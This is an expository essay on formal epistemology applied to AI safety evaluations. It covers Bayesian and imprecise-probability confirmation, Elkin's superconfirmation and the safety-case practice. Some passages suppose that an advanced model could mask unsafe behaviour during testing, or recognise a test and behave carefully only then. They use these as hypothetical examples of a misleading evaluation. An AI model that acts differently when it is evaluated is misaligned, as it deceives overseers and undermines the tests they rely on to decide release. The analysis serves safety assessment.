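# Whether passed safety evaluations confirm that an AI model is safe when priors are imprecise

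## What it means for a passed evaluation to confirm safety

A safety evaluation is a test, with a stated criterion for passing, meant to show whether an AI model is safe. For example, testers might give a model a thousand office tasks in a simulated company and pass it only if it never deletes files or moves money without permission. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and outside assessors use them to check that decision. How strongly a pass supports the claim that a model is safe depends on how often an unsafe model would pass the same test. What assessors can conclude from a pass also depends on how probable it was before the test that the model was safe. For a new kind of AI model, they may be unable to defend any single figure for that probability.

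Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief and evidence with mathematics, can represent an imprecise prior as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A passed evaluation can then be evidence of safety under some probabilities in the set but not others. Lee Elkin's 2017 dissertation uses the word "superconfirmation" for evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis under every member of the set. This idea builds on the simpler case of an assessor with one probability.

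### Evaluations and safety cases

An evaluation result can be one piece of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, where it formally began in 1965, and lists car making, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that adopted it later. Marie Buhl and colleagues were among those who applied it to the most capable AI models, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They take "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. The practice is still new in AI. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for the company, and by November the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them.

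Passed evaluations are only part of what a safety case can contain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes them as empirical evidence and lists other kinds, such as expert judgement and explanations of why a model behaves as it does. Feakins and colleagues accept testing as part of the work before release, but they object to AI safety cases that rest on a developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made particular decisions throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are one step among many.

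### Stating the hypothesis exactly

Let S be the hypothesis that the model is safe and E the evidence that it passed the evaluation. S needs an exact wording, because the word "safe" alone doesn't specify which facts would make S true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two claims a developer could make about cyberattacks. The first is that the deployed system poses no cyber risk at all, and the second is that the probability of harm above a certain financial loss or number of deaths is at most some percentage. The first claim is stronger, so an argument for it may deserve less confidence. A workable S is numerical like the second, for example that the rate of severe unauthorised actions in deployment is at most b, where b might be one in 10,000 tasks. Assessors would still have to agree which actions count as severe, and which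 users and tools "deployment" covers.

The choice of b changes what a pass shows. Suppose the test has 1,000 independent tasks, one severe unauthorised action means failure, and the model misbehaves as often in the test as it will in deployment. A model that misbehaves at rate r then passes with probability $(1-r)^{1000}$, which is 0.95 for a rate of one in 19,500 and 0.38 for one in 1,034. If b is one in 10,000, the model with the lower rate is safe and the other is unsafe. If b is zero, both are unsafe, and the test barely distinguishes the model with the lower rate from a perfect model, which would pass every time.

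The assumption that a model will behave in deployment as it did in the test is a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that one fault, reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

S now includes a probability, the rate b, which is different from an assessor's degree of belief that S is true. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20. The forecast is about tomorrow's weather, while the 95% figure is about how far to trust the forecast. Likewise, "at most one severe unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks" is a statement about the model, and an assessor can be 50% or 90% confident that it is true.

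### Bayes's theorem and the likelihood ratio

The assessor's probability for S before the test is the prior, written P(S). The likelihoods are the probability of a pass if the model is safe, P(E | S), and the probability of a pass if it is unsafe, P(E | ¬S). Bayes's theorem combines these into the probability of S after the pass:

$$P(S\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E\mid S)\,P(S)+P(E\mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S)}$$

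If the two models just described are the only possibilities, a pass has probability 0.95 when the model is safe and 0.38 when it is not. These figures are hypothetical. With a prior of 0.5 that the model is safe, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the denominator is 0.475 + (0.38 × 0.5) = 0.665. Dividing gives 0.714, so a pass raises the assessor's probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 71%.

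The same calculation is easier in odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.95 / 0.38 = 2.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.5 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.714.

The likelihood ratio also determines whether a pass raises or lowers the probability of S. For any prior strictly between 0 and 1, S becomes more probable if safe models pass more often than unsafe ones, stays equally probable if both pass equally often, and becomes less probable if unsafe models pass more often. This follows from Bayes's theorem because the denominator, the overall probability of a pass, is a weighted average of the two likelihoods. When safe models pass more often, P(E | S) is above that average.

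If passing a test would support S, failing it would count against S. In the example, a failure has probability 0.05 if the model is safe and 0.62 if it is not, so a failure would lower the assessor's probability for S from 0.5 to about 0.075. An assessor who counts a pass as evidence of safety cannot also count a failure as evidence of safety, for instance by arguing that a model which misbehaves openly has nothing to hide.

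### Incremental and absolute confirmation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes two senses in which philosophers use the word "confirm". Confirmation is incremental when evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, however slightly, and absolute when evidence leaves that probability above a set threshold. The threshold is one half in the simplest version, though people who release AI models to the public might well want a much higher one.

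Evidence can provide either kind of confirmation without the other. After a positive test for a very rare disease, a patient can still be more likely healthy than not, even though the result has made the disease more likely. Similarly, if the threshold in the running example is 0.9, the pass provides only incremental confirmation, because it raises the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.714. With a likelihood ratio of 2.5, an assessor's prior must be above 0.783 for the posterior to exceed 0.9.

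Conversely, suppose an assessor starts at 0.99 and gets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The probability falls to 0.98, which is still far above the threshold, even though the evidence counts against safety. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1968 that we should not say evidence confirms a hypothesis if it lowers the hypothesis's probability, even if that probability remains close to 1. A pass could be evidence of this kind if unsafe models passed more often than safe ones. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes this possibility seriously because an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during testing.

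The incremental sense is therefore the right one for asking whether a pass is evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the strength of such evidence. The increase in probability depends on the prior. The same pass adds 0.214 to a prior of 0.5 but only 0.057 to a prior of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 in both cases, so it is a convenient way to describe the test itself, as long as everyone accepts the two likelihoods.

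### Credal sets

When assessors cannot settle on one prior, they can keep several. A credal set represents an imprecise state of belief as a set of probability functions, called its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which every member has a complete and precise set of opinions. The believer holds only the opinions that all the members share. If every member gives S a probability above one half, the believer thinks S is more likely than not. If only some do, the believer has no settled view on whether it is.

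The standard rule for learning is to update member by member: each function applies Bayes's theorem separately, and any function that gave the evidence probability zero drops out. Here are three members who accept the likelihoods of the running example and differ in their priors:

| Prior for S | After the pass | Gain | Above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.117 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.214 | no |
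| 0.8 | 0.909 | 0.109 | yes |

All three agree that the pass is evidence of safety. They disagree on whether it is enough evidence to clear a threshold of 0.9.

The lower probability of S is the smallest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. (Strictly, they are the infimum and supremum, since an infinite set may approach a bound without reaching it.) In the table, the pass raises the lower probability from 0.1 to 0.217 and the upper probability from 0.8 to 0.909. These two numbers omit some of the information in the set. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in some unknown mixture. The probability of drawing blue may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so may the probability of drawing yellow, but the two intervals don't show that these probabilities sum to exactly 2/3 in every member of the set.

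A credal set is convex if it contains every weighted average, or mixture, of its members. The three-member set in the table is not convex, because an equal mixture of the members at 0.1 and 0.5 would give S a prior of 0.3, and no member does. Whether a credal set should be convex is disputed.

### Why a single prior may be hard to defend

Engineers can base a prior for an aircraft part on accident records and long experience of how similar parts break. Navaie argues that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI models behave acceptably by human standards, lacks such base rates, well-defined failure modes, and systems whose behaviour stays stable over time. A developer can look back at its own earlier models, but the new one is usually more capable, so the old record may not carry over. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence in even a small fragment of a safety case.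 For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities doesn't settle the prior for someone with no information, because the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose assessors know only that a model's rate of severe unauthorised actions lies between one in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000, and that S requires a rate of at most one in 10,000. If they spread their belief evenly over the rate, S gets a prior of 0.09. If they spread it evenly over the average number of tasks per unauthorised action, which is the reciprocal of the rate, S gets 0.91. The example adapts an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a case from climate science. Assessors can avoid choosing arbitrarily between the two priors by using a credal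 set that contains both.

Another argument for imprecise probabilities is that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a probability near 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may also give 0.5, because nothing favours either side. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, would give the second person the whole range from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise probabilities answer that the difference in evidence affects how the two people should respond to new tosses. Three heads in a row should change the second person's probability a good deal and the first person's hardly at all. This answer accounts for the difference in evidence, but it does not by itself justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin.

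Groups also often assess safety together. A developer's staff, an outside tester and a regulator may hold different priors for good reasons, and averaging those priors would hide the disagreement. Levi argued that sets of probabilities represent a divided group better than any single probability function. Elkin and Gregory Wheeler reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about equally competent people who disagree.

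### The case for precise credences

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that precise credences (degrees of belief) are always rationally permissible, even when the evidence is unclear. Her opponents hold that it is sometimes irrational to have a precise credence, and that unclear evidence calls for a set of credences instead.

Carr first argues that the defenders of sets are open to their own charge of arbitrariness. If 0.5 is an arbitrary prior, so is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, since nothing in the evidence favours an upper end of 0.8 over 0.80001. The defenders of sets could allow both intervals, but then a defender of precise credences can equally allow several precise ones. They could use the full range from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem but leaves them with no opinion about almost anything. Or they could blur the edges of the set by giving some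 members more weight than others. Carr thinks this is the best reply, but also that it concedes her point, because such weights look just like an ordinary person's degrees of belief about which credence the evidence supports.

She therefore proposes that a person with unclear evidence should have a precise credence in the hypothesis and, separately, be uncertain whether that credence is the rational one. She denies that having a precise credence means claiming too much. A credence of 0.5 in heads measures how strongly someone relies on heads in reasoning and choice, and having it doesn't mean asserting that the coin is fair. Even if the evidence supports no definite number, she argues, it doesn't follow that the person should have an imprecise credence. Similarly, if a man promises to pay £100 to anyone who wears neon yellow trousers and someone turns up in a borderline shade, it may be indeterminate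 whether he owes the money, but he has no duty to pay in some indeterminate way.

Carr's argument from arbitrariness is persuasive against anyone who thinks the evidence dictates the exact end points of a credal set. It is weaker when the set only records how far assessors have got in stating or reconciling their opinions. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed the theory of imprecise probabilities, mostly read his sets as incomplete in this way, and Carr says she is not arguing against this reading. She also declines to say which precise credence is rational when the evidence is unclear, and holds that a view like hers should not try to.

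An assessor who follows her therefore still has to choose a number, and has reason to check the results under the others. One who weighted the three priors in the table equally might adopt their average, 0.467, and would move to 0.686 after the pass. Other weights would give different figures, but a pass would raise every one of them as long as the likelihoods stay at 0.95 and 0.38.

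## Superconfirmation, superdisconfirmation and superirrelevance

An assessor can therefore know that the pass is evidence of safety without settling on a prior. Elkin's (2017) dissertation, *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, bases its strongest definitions of confirmation on this kind of agreement. The dissertation concerns scientific hypotheses in general and does not discuss AI, so the safety evaluation examples here apply its terms in a new area.

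### The definitions

Suppose every member of a credal set gives the pass, E, a probability above zero. Then:

- E superconfirms S if P(S | E) > P(S) under every member.
- E superdisconfirms S if P(S | E) < P(S) under every member.
- E is superirrelevant to S if P(S | E) = P(S) under every member.

In all other cases, confirmation is indeterminate. The probability of S may rise under some members and fall under others, or rise under some and stay the same under the rest.

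The definitions compare each member's probability after the pass with the same member's probability before it. Suppose a set has priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the likelihoods of a pass are those of the running example, 0.95 for a safe model and 0.38 for an unsafe one. The pass raises the three probabilities to 0.385, 0.714 and 0.909, so it superconfirms S. It doesn't matter that the first member's new probability, 0.385, is still far below the third member's prior of 0.8. A definition that uses only the lower and upper probabilities doesn't compare each member with itself, and can give a different answer.

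Superirrelevance is a demanding condition. It requires P(S | E) to equal P(S) under every member, so S and E must be probabilistically independent under all of them.

Elkin calls the demand for unanimity "extremity" if the credal set is convex and "weak extremity" if it need not be. He allows sets with gaps because some intermediate probabilities make little sense. In an urn of 100 balls, for example, the proportion of red balls can be 0.25 or 0.26 but not 0.25816, so a person might reasonably leave 0.25816 out of the set.

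### Determinate and indeterminate support

The prefix "super" comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. The word "red", for example, has no sharp boundary, and speakers could draw one in many places without misusing the word. Supervaluationists call each acceptable way of drawing it an admissible precisification. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of them, as "this fire engine is red" is. If "this brick is red" is true on some precisifications and false on others, it is indeterminate whether the brick is red.

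Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, applies the theory to belief by treating each function in a credal set as one precisification of a person's state of mind. She is more confident that a fair coin will land heads than that she will someday find a four-leafed clover, so every function in her set gives the clover a probability below 0.5. But no exact number is determinately her credence, because one function gives 0.09992 and another gives 0.10001. She also regards finding the clover as independent of whether the number of stars is even. Supposing that the number is even therefore leaves the clover's probability unchanged in each function, so in Elkin's terms that supposition is superirrelevant to finding the clover.

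On this reading, a pass that superconfirms S determinately supports it, but other claims about the same pass can still be indeterminate. With a threshold of 0.9, S has a probability of 0.909 under one function in the set and falls below the threshold under the other two, so it is indeterminate whether the pass confirms S in the absolute sense. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) later extended the approach to choices. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every function in the set, and its status is indeterminate if it is permissible under only some of them. If a release is permissible only above the threshold, assessors could agree that the evaluation supports safety and still have no determinate answer on whether to release the model.

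Supervaluationism can also be an alternative to credal sets rather than an interpretation of them. *Vagueness and imprecise credence* proposes, as a rival to imprecise probabilities, that the word "credence" is itself vague. One advantage it claims is a simpler treatment of sentences that relate a person's beliefs at two times. Claims about confirmation do this, since they compare belief before and after the evidence. Elkin's definitions should carry over to the rival view, with "every admissible way of making her credence precise" in place of "every member".

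### What follows if all members share the likelihoods

Write p for a member's prior in S, a for the probability that a safe model passes and b for the probability that an unsafe one does. Subtracting the prior from the posterior that Bayes's theorem gives, and putting both over the same denominator, yields

$$P(S\mid E)-P(S)=\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}-p=\frac{p\,[a-ap-b(1-p)]}{ap+b(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

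The denominator is the overall probability of a pass, which is positive, and p(1 − p) is positive for every prior p strictly between 0 and 1. The change in the probability of S therefore has the same sign as a − b for any such prior.

If all members agree on a and b, disagreement about the prior alone cannot prevent superconfirmation. Assessors with priors of 0.001 and 0.999 will both count a pass as evidence of safety if safe models pass more often than unsafe ones. They do not need to check each member of the set separately, because comparing a with b is enough even when the set is infinite.

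The table applies the formula to three hypothetical evaluations. The running example has a = 0.95 and b = 0.38. In the uninformative evaluation, no model can fail because the tasks give it no access to files or money. The misleading evaluation has a = 0.90 and b = 0.99 because safe models sometimes fail by accident, while unsafe models recognise the test and take special care.

| Prior for S | After a pass, running example | After a pass, uninformative evaluation | After a pass, misleading evaluation |
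|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.2 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.8 | 0.909 | 0.8 | 0.784 |

A pass superconfirms S in the running example, is superirrelevant to S in the uninformative evaluation, and superdisconfirms S in the misleading one. A failure would superdisconfirm S in the running example, lowering the three members' probabilities for S to 0.020, 0.075 and 0.244. It would also be superirrelevant to S in the uninformative evaluation, and would superconfirm S in the misleading one.

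The formula also gives the size of each change. In the running example, the members at 0.2 and 0.8 have the same numerator, 0.16 × 0.57 = 0.0912. The denominator, the probability of a pass, is 0.494 for the member at 0.2 and 0.836 for the member at 0.8, so the probability of S rises by 0.185 for the first and 0.109 for the second.

Superconfirmation requires no minimum increase in probability. If unsafe models passed with probability 0.949 instead of 0.38, a pass would still superconfirm S, but it would raise a prior of 0.5 only to about 0.5003. A developer who reports that a pass superconfirms safety has answered the objection that the result depends on the choice of prior, but the test may still barely distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

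### When it is reasonable to share likelihoods

People with different priors often have good reason to agree on the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) describes a blood test for HIV that gives a positive result for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A doctor can use these error rates for any patient because they are properties of the test, but the prior depends on the patient's risk group. A positive result raises a prior of 0.10 to 0.69 and a prior of 0.001 to 0.02. A doctor who did not know the patient's risk group could keep both priors, and the result would superconfirm infection.

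The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that science depends on substantial agreement about likelihoods, which express what a hypothesis implies about the evidence. If one scientist thinks a theory makes some result very likely and another thinks it makes the result very unlikely, they are arguably using one name for two different theories, and no experiment could settle their dispute. The article accepts that exact agreement on the numbers is sometimes too much to expect.

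In the running example, the likelihoods follow from the stated rates of misbehaviour, so anyone who accepts the description of the two models and the test has to accept these likelihoods. But assessors who disagree about how an unsafe model would behave in the test do not share a value for b.

### Dogmatic priors

If p is 0 or 1, then p(1 − p) is zero and no evidence changes the probability of S. One such dogmatic prior in the set turns superconfirmation into indeterminate confirmation, because the probability of S rises under the other members but stays the same under this one.

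In an example from Rinard, all the functions share the same likelihoods. The marbles in an urn are either all green or exactly one tenth green, and someone draws a green one. The probability of drawing green is 1 if all the marbles are green and 0.1 otherwise. The draw raises a prior of 0.1 that all the marbles are green to 0.526 and a prior of 0.5 to 0.909, but it leaves priors of 0 and 1 unchanged. If the credal set contains every prior from 0 to 1 inclusive, the draw therefore does not superconfirm that all the marbles are green. If the set excludes only 0 and 1, the draw does superconfirm it, although the lower and upper probabilities remain 0 and 1.

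There are good reasons to exclude the end points. Suppose a woman is certain that one urn holds only green marbles and knows nothing about the colours in a mystery urn. Rinard argues that she should be determinately more confident of drawing green from the all-green urn than from the mystery urn. So every function in her set must give green from the mystery urn a lower probability than green from the all-green urn, and therefore a probability below 1. Similarly, assessors should be more confident of many well-established facts than of the safety of an untested AI model, which excludes a prior of 1. They should also be more confident that the model is safe than that some known falsehood is true, which excludes a prior of 0.

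Elkin's assumption of regularity has the same effect. He makes it when he sets out the ordinary Bayesian definitions for a single probability function, and his wording requires every proposition to have a probability above zero. S and its negation then both have probabilities above zero, so neither can have probability 1.

### Elkin's computed counterexample

Elkin thinks that mixed verdicts are common even when all members share the likelihoods, and offers a computation to show it. His program draws 1,000 random priors between 0 and 0.99 and updates each by Bayes's theorem. The likelihoods are fixed and almost equal, at 0.499999999999998 if the hypothesis is true and 0.499999999999999 if it is false. The program then checks whether each posterior is smaller than its prior.

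In one of two results Elkin reports, a prior of 0.0741474379509381 falls to 0.0741474379509379, so the evidence disconfirms the hypothesis. In the other, a prior of 0.98731093984731 does not change, and he concludes that the evidence is irrelevant for this member. None of the three relations would therefore hold for a set that contained both members. The program produced several such conflicts, and Elkin infers that updating even a small convex region of a credal set will very probably give mixed results.

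The sign formula rules this out. Here a − b is −10⁻¹⁵, which is tiny but negative, so every prior strictly between 0 and 1 has to fall. For the prior of 0.98731093984731 the formula gives

$$\frac{0.98731\times 0.01269\times(-10^{-15})}{0.5}\approx -2.5\times 10^{-17}$$

If the printed prior is exact, the true posterior is about 0.987310939847309975.

The program could not represent such a small difference. It used the software's default, double precision (53 binary digits), at which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The fall is less than a quarter of that gap, so the program rounded the posterior to the prior. Near 0.074, neighbouring numbers are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart and the fall is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the program could represent it.

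The "irrelevance" is therefore a rounding error. It should also recur for priors above about 0.97, where the fall in probability is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers. Around twenty of the 1,000 random priors should lie in that region, though rounding at intermediate steps could change the number of false ties somewhat. This would explain why Elkin found several conflicts. In exact arithmetic there are no conflicts, and his evidence superdisconfirms the hypothesis for the whole range of priors between 0 and 1.

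The correction also affects an advantage that Elkin claims for his definitions. He argues that a person with one precise prior has no guarantee that a slightly different prior would give the same verdict, whereas superconfirmation shows that the verdict holds across a range of priors. But if the two likelihoods, a and b, are fixed, the person with one prior already has that guarantee for every non-dogmatic prior. Elkin's argument holds only if changing the prior also changes a or b. That can happen when "unsafe" covers several possibilities with different pass rates, because b is then an average weighted by their probabilities.

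### Can one member veto the rest?

Elkin also finds the definitions implausible because they require unanimity. Evidence that confirms a hypothesis under every function in the set but one does not superconfirm it. Elkin objects that one function can "tyrannically undermine a strong majority", and says this danger grows with the size of the set. He argues that inquirers who had to wait for unanimity might die before they reached a verdict, and that science would come to a halt.

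The objection is weak when all members of a credal set share the same likelihoods. Suppose 999 members have a prior of 0.5 and one has a prior of 1. In the running example, a pass raises the 999 to 0.714 and leaves the last at 1, so confirmation is indeterminate. This is a real case of the problem Elkin describes, but excluding dogmatic priors (0 or 1) removes it. Adding more members with the same likelihoods and non-dogmatic priors cannot bring it back, so size alone does not make a credal set vulnerable. The objection becomes serious when likelihoods differ between members, because a pass may then fail to raise the probability of safety even for a member with a non-dogmatic prior.

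A defender of the definitions could accept that such cases are indeterminate but deny that this halts inquiry. Jon Williamson similarly objects that conflict within a credal set paralyses decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imprecise probabilities replies that one purpose of using sets is to represent options that a person cannot rank. In the same way, assessors who find that a pass gives indeterminate confirmation can report which members of the set differ from the rest and which assumption explains the difference. If it is the assumption that unsafe models recognise the test, they have a reason to design a test that is harder to recognise. Elkin's prediction that science would halt assumes that nobody can act or investigate further until all members agree, which his definitions do not require.

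Another option is to remove some of the dissenting members. The same article mentions a proposal, inspired by the work of Wilson and Cattaneo, to drop members that gave the observed evidence an extremely small probability, and says that the details still need work. The proposal would not remove every dissenting member. In the running example, a prior of 1 gives a pass probability 0.95, more than any other prior does, so a pass is no reason to drop it. A prior of 0 gives a pass probability 0.38, which is not extremely small. But it would give five independent passes a probability of only about 0.008, so after five passes a rule with a suitable cut-off could remove the prior of 0 while keeping the prior of 1.

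Assessors could also treat some probability functions in the credal set as more credible than others. Gärdenfors and Sahlin add an index of reliability to the set, and Lyon adds a privileged "best guess" probability. With either addition, assessors could say that the pass supports safety on the most credible view and separately record the functions under which it does not.

A majority in an infinite set can be defined only with some such weighting. The intervals from 0.2 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 0.21 both contain infinitely many priors, so counting cannot establish which group of priors is larger. Elkin's complaint about a "strong majority" needs a measure of size that he does not provide. But once assessors have weights that sum to one, they can average the priors into a single probability function. If they base their decisions on that average, they have in effect gone back to a precise probability,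 much as Carr argued about weighted sets.

Letting a single member block superconfirmation can be useful in safety work, since a pass that supports safety only on some views of how unsafe models behave is weaker evidence than one that supports it on all of them. But requiring every member to agree is not always cautious. A member that assigns S a prior of 1 also blocks superdisconfirmation when the model fails, because its probability for S stays at 1. A developer who insisted on including that member could say that even a failed evaluation did not determinately count against safety.

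Elkin responds to the veto by looking for a less strict standard. He next tries a definition based on how new evidence changes the prices at which a person would buy or sell a bet on the hypothesis.

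## Definitions that look only at the lower and upper probability

### Confirmation by betting prices

A bet on S pays £1 if the model is safe and nothing if it is not. An assessor with a single probability of 0.6 for S would buy the bet for less than £0.60 and sell it for more. An assessor with a credal set may have a gap between her buying and selling prices. Her lower prevision is the most she would pay for the bet, and her upper prevision is the least she would sell it for. Because the bet pays either £1 or nothing, these prices equal her lower and upper probabilities for S. With priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, she would pay up to £0.20 and sell for £0.80 or more.

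*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) explains why a bettor needs a gap between her buying and selling prices. If she had to take the other side of every bet she declined, she would have to sell the bet on S at £0.30, because she won't buy it at that price. Her lower probability for "not safe" is also 0.2, so she would have to sell the opposite bet at £0.30 too. She would collect £0.60 and pay out £1 whether or not the model is safe. She avoids this loss if she may decline both sides of a bet. The paper also reports a theorem that her buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some credal set. Her prices are coherent if no combination of bets she accepts loses money in every case, and if she accepts every combination that wins money in every case.

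Elkin's previsions-based definition of confirmation uses only these prices:

- E confirms S if the lower probability of S rises and the upper probability does not fall.
- E disconfirms S if the upper probability falls and the lower probability does not rise.
- E is irrelevant to S if neither changes.

In the running example, a safe model passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.38. A pass raises the assessor's prices from £0.20 to £0.385 and from £0.80 to £0.909, so it confirms S under this definition. Elkin likes the definition because it is easier to satisfy than superconfirmation, and because asking experts for prices is a practical way to find out what they think.

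A single member with a prior of 1 rules out superconfirmation, but it doesn't rule out confirmation under this definition, because the upper probability only has to stay where it is. A member with a prior of 0 still rules out confirmation, because it keeps the lower probability at 0.

Elkin objects that the three categories leave some cases out. Suppose the evidence narrows the interval for S from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6. The lower probability has risen and the upper probability has fallen, so the evidence neither confirms nor disconfirms S, and it isn't irrelevant to S either. He thinks "indeterminate" would be an odd description, since the person has become less uncertain. Saying that evidence confirms S whenever it raises the lower probability would not work, because the interval for "not safe" has also narrowed from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6, and the same evidence would then confirm both S and its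 negation.

### Seven categories

Elkin next gives the missing cases names of their own. He calls the result the sensitivity theory:

| Category | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | rises | rises or stays |
| U-confirmation | stays | rises |
| Disconfirmation | falls or stays | falls |
| L-disconfirmation | falls | stays |
| Irrelevance | stays | stays |
| Precision | rises | falls |
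| Dilation | falls | rises |

Each bound can rise, fall or stay the same, and each of the nine combinations belongs to exactly one category. Elkin complains that this scheme is much more complicated than the three categories of ordinary Bayesian confirmation. He also objects to U-confirmation and L-disconfirmation. If an interval grows from 0.2–0.6 to 0.2–0.7, the optimists on the imaginary committee have become more optimistic and the pessimists have not changed their view, so their disagreement has grown. He thinks confirmation should mean an increase in belief rather than in imprecision.

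However, evidence can raise every member's probability and also widen the interval. In the running example, a pass raises one member's probability of safety from 0.1 to 0.217 and another's from 0.2 to 0.385, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.167. Both probabilities rise, and the pass belongs to Elkin's own category of confirmation. A wider interval is therefore not by itself a reason to deny that a pass is evidence of safety.

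### How the bounds relate to the members

Superconfirmation implies confirmation in the previsions-based sense, as long as some member of the set actually reaches each bound. Write $\underline{P}(S)$ for the lower probability of S and $\overline{P}(S)$ for the upper. Suppose E superconfirms S, and let m be a member that gives S the lowest probability after the pass. Then

$$\underline{P}(S)\le m(S)<m(S\mid E)=\underline{P}(S\mid E)$$

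The first step holds because no member's prior is below the lower probability, and the second because the pass raises every member. For the upper probability, let M be a member that gives S the highest probability before the pass:

$$\overline{P}(S)=M(S)<M(S\mid E)\le \overline{P}(S\mid E)$$

A finite set always contains such members. If an infinite set does not reach its bounds, superconfirmation guarantees only that neither bound falls.

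The converse fails. Suppose a pass moves three members' probabilities for S from 0.3 to 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.55 and from 0.8 to 0.9. The lower probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the upper from 0.8 to 0.9, so the pass confirms S in the previsions-based sense. But the middle member's probability that the model is safe falls, and the lower and upper probabilities don't show this. The fall can happen if that member assigns a pass probability of 0.66 to a safe model and 0.81 to an unsafe one, while the other two assign a higher pass probability to safe models than to unsafe ones.

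If all members share the likelihoods, the difference almost disappears. The posterior is then the same increasing function of the prior for every member, so the members stay in the same order and the one with the lowest prior has the lowest posterior. When both bounds lie strictly between 0 and 1, a pass raises both exactly when it superconfirms S.

### Interval dominance

Elkin's last candidate definition compares a hypothesis with its rival after updating on the evidence. One hypothesis strictly dominates another if its lower probability is above the other's upper probability. Evidence E confirms S if S strictly dominates "not safe" given E, and disconfirms S if "not safe" strictly dominates S given E. As before, E is irrelevant if neither bound changes.

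For S and its negation, this comparison is just a threshold. The member that gives S its lowest probability gives "not safe" its highest, so

$$\overline{P}(\neg S\mid E)=1-\underline{P}(S\mid E)$$

S therefore dominates exactly when its lower probability after the pass is above one half. With priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, one pass superconfirms S but leaves its lower probability at 0.385, so S does not dominate. Suppose the model then passes a second test with the same likelihoods, and the two results are independent given whether the model is safe. Together, the two passes raise the lowest member's odds from 0.25 to 1.5625, which is a probability of 0.610, so S now dominates.

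Interval dominance is thus a kind of absolute confirmation, and Elkin shows that Good's objection to absolute confirmation applies to it. If the priors for S range from 0.05 to 0.2, a pass raises the lowest to 0.116 and the highest to 0.385, so every member of the set now assigns a much higher probability to the model being safe. But the upper probability is still below one half, so the pass disconfirms S under this definition.

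The categories also overlap. Suppose the priors are 0.6 and 0.8 and no model can fail the evaluation. A pass then changes neither probability, so it is irrelevant to S. It also confirms S, because S dominated "not safe" before the test and still does.

Elkin finds dominance attractive for ranking several rival theories because it leaves them unranked while their intervals overlap. But this use lets a developer make safety look better supported just by dividing the ways of being unsafe more finely. Suppose assessors split "not safe" into two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe by accident and that it is unsafe and hides the fact. S might have a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, the accident hypothesis between 0.25 and 0.35, and the hiding hypothesis between 0.2 and 0.3. S then dominates each of the other two, although no member of the set gives S a probability above 0.5.

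Elkin concludes that none of his four candidate definitions is satisfactory, but allows that one might use different definitions in different contexts. That seems right for safety evaluations. Superconfirmation is a suitable test of whether a pass is evidence of safety, and a threshold for the lower probability, which need not be one half, is suitable for testing whether the evidence is enough to release the model.

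### Belief inertia

A lower probability is useful for decisions about release only if evidence can raise it. Suppose some assessors want to be as open-minded as possible, so they include every prior for S strictly between 0 and 1. The pass in the running example multiplies every member's odds by 2.5, so it superconfirms S. But the lower probability is still 0 and the upper probability is still 1. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, a member whose prior odds were q/(1 − q) divided by 2.5 now has probability q for S, so the new probabilities fill the same interval as the old ones.

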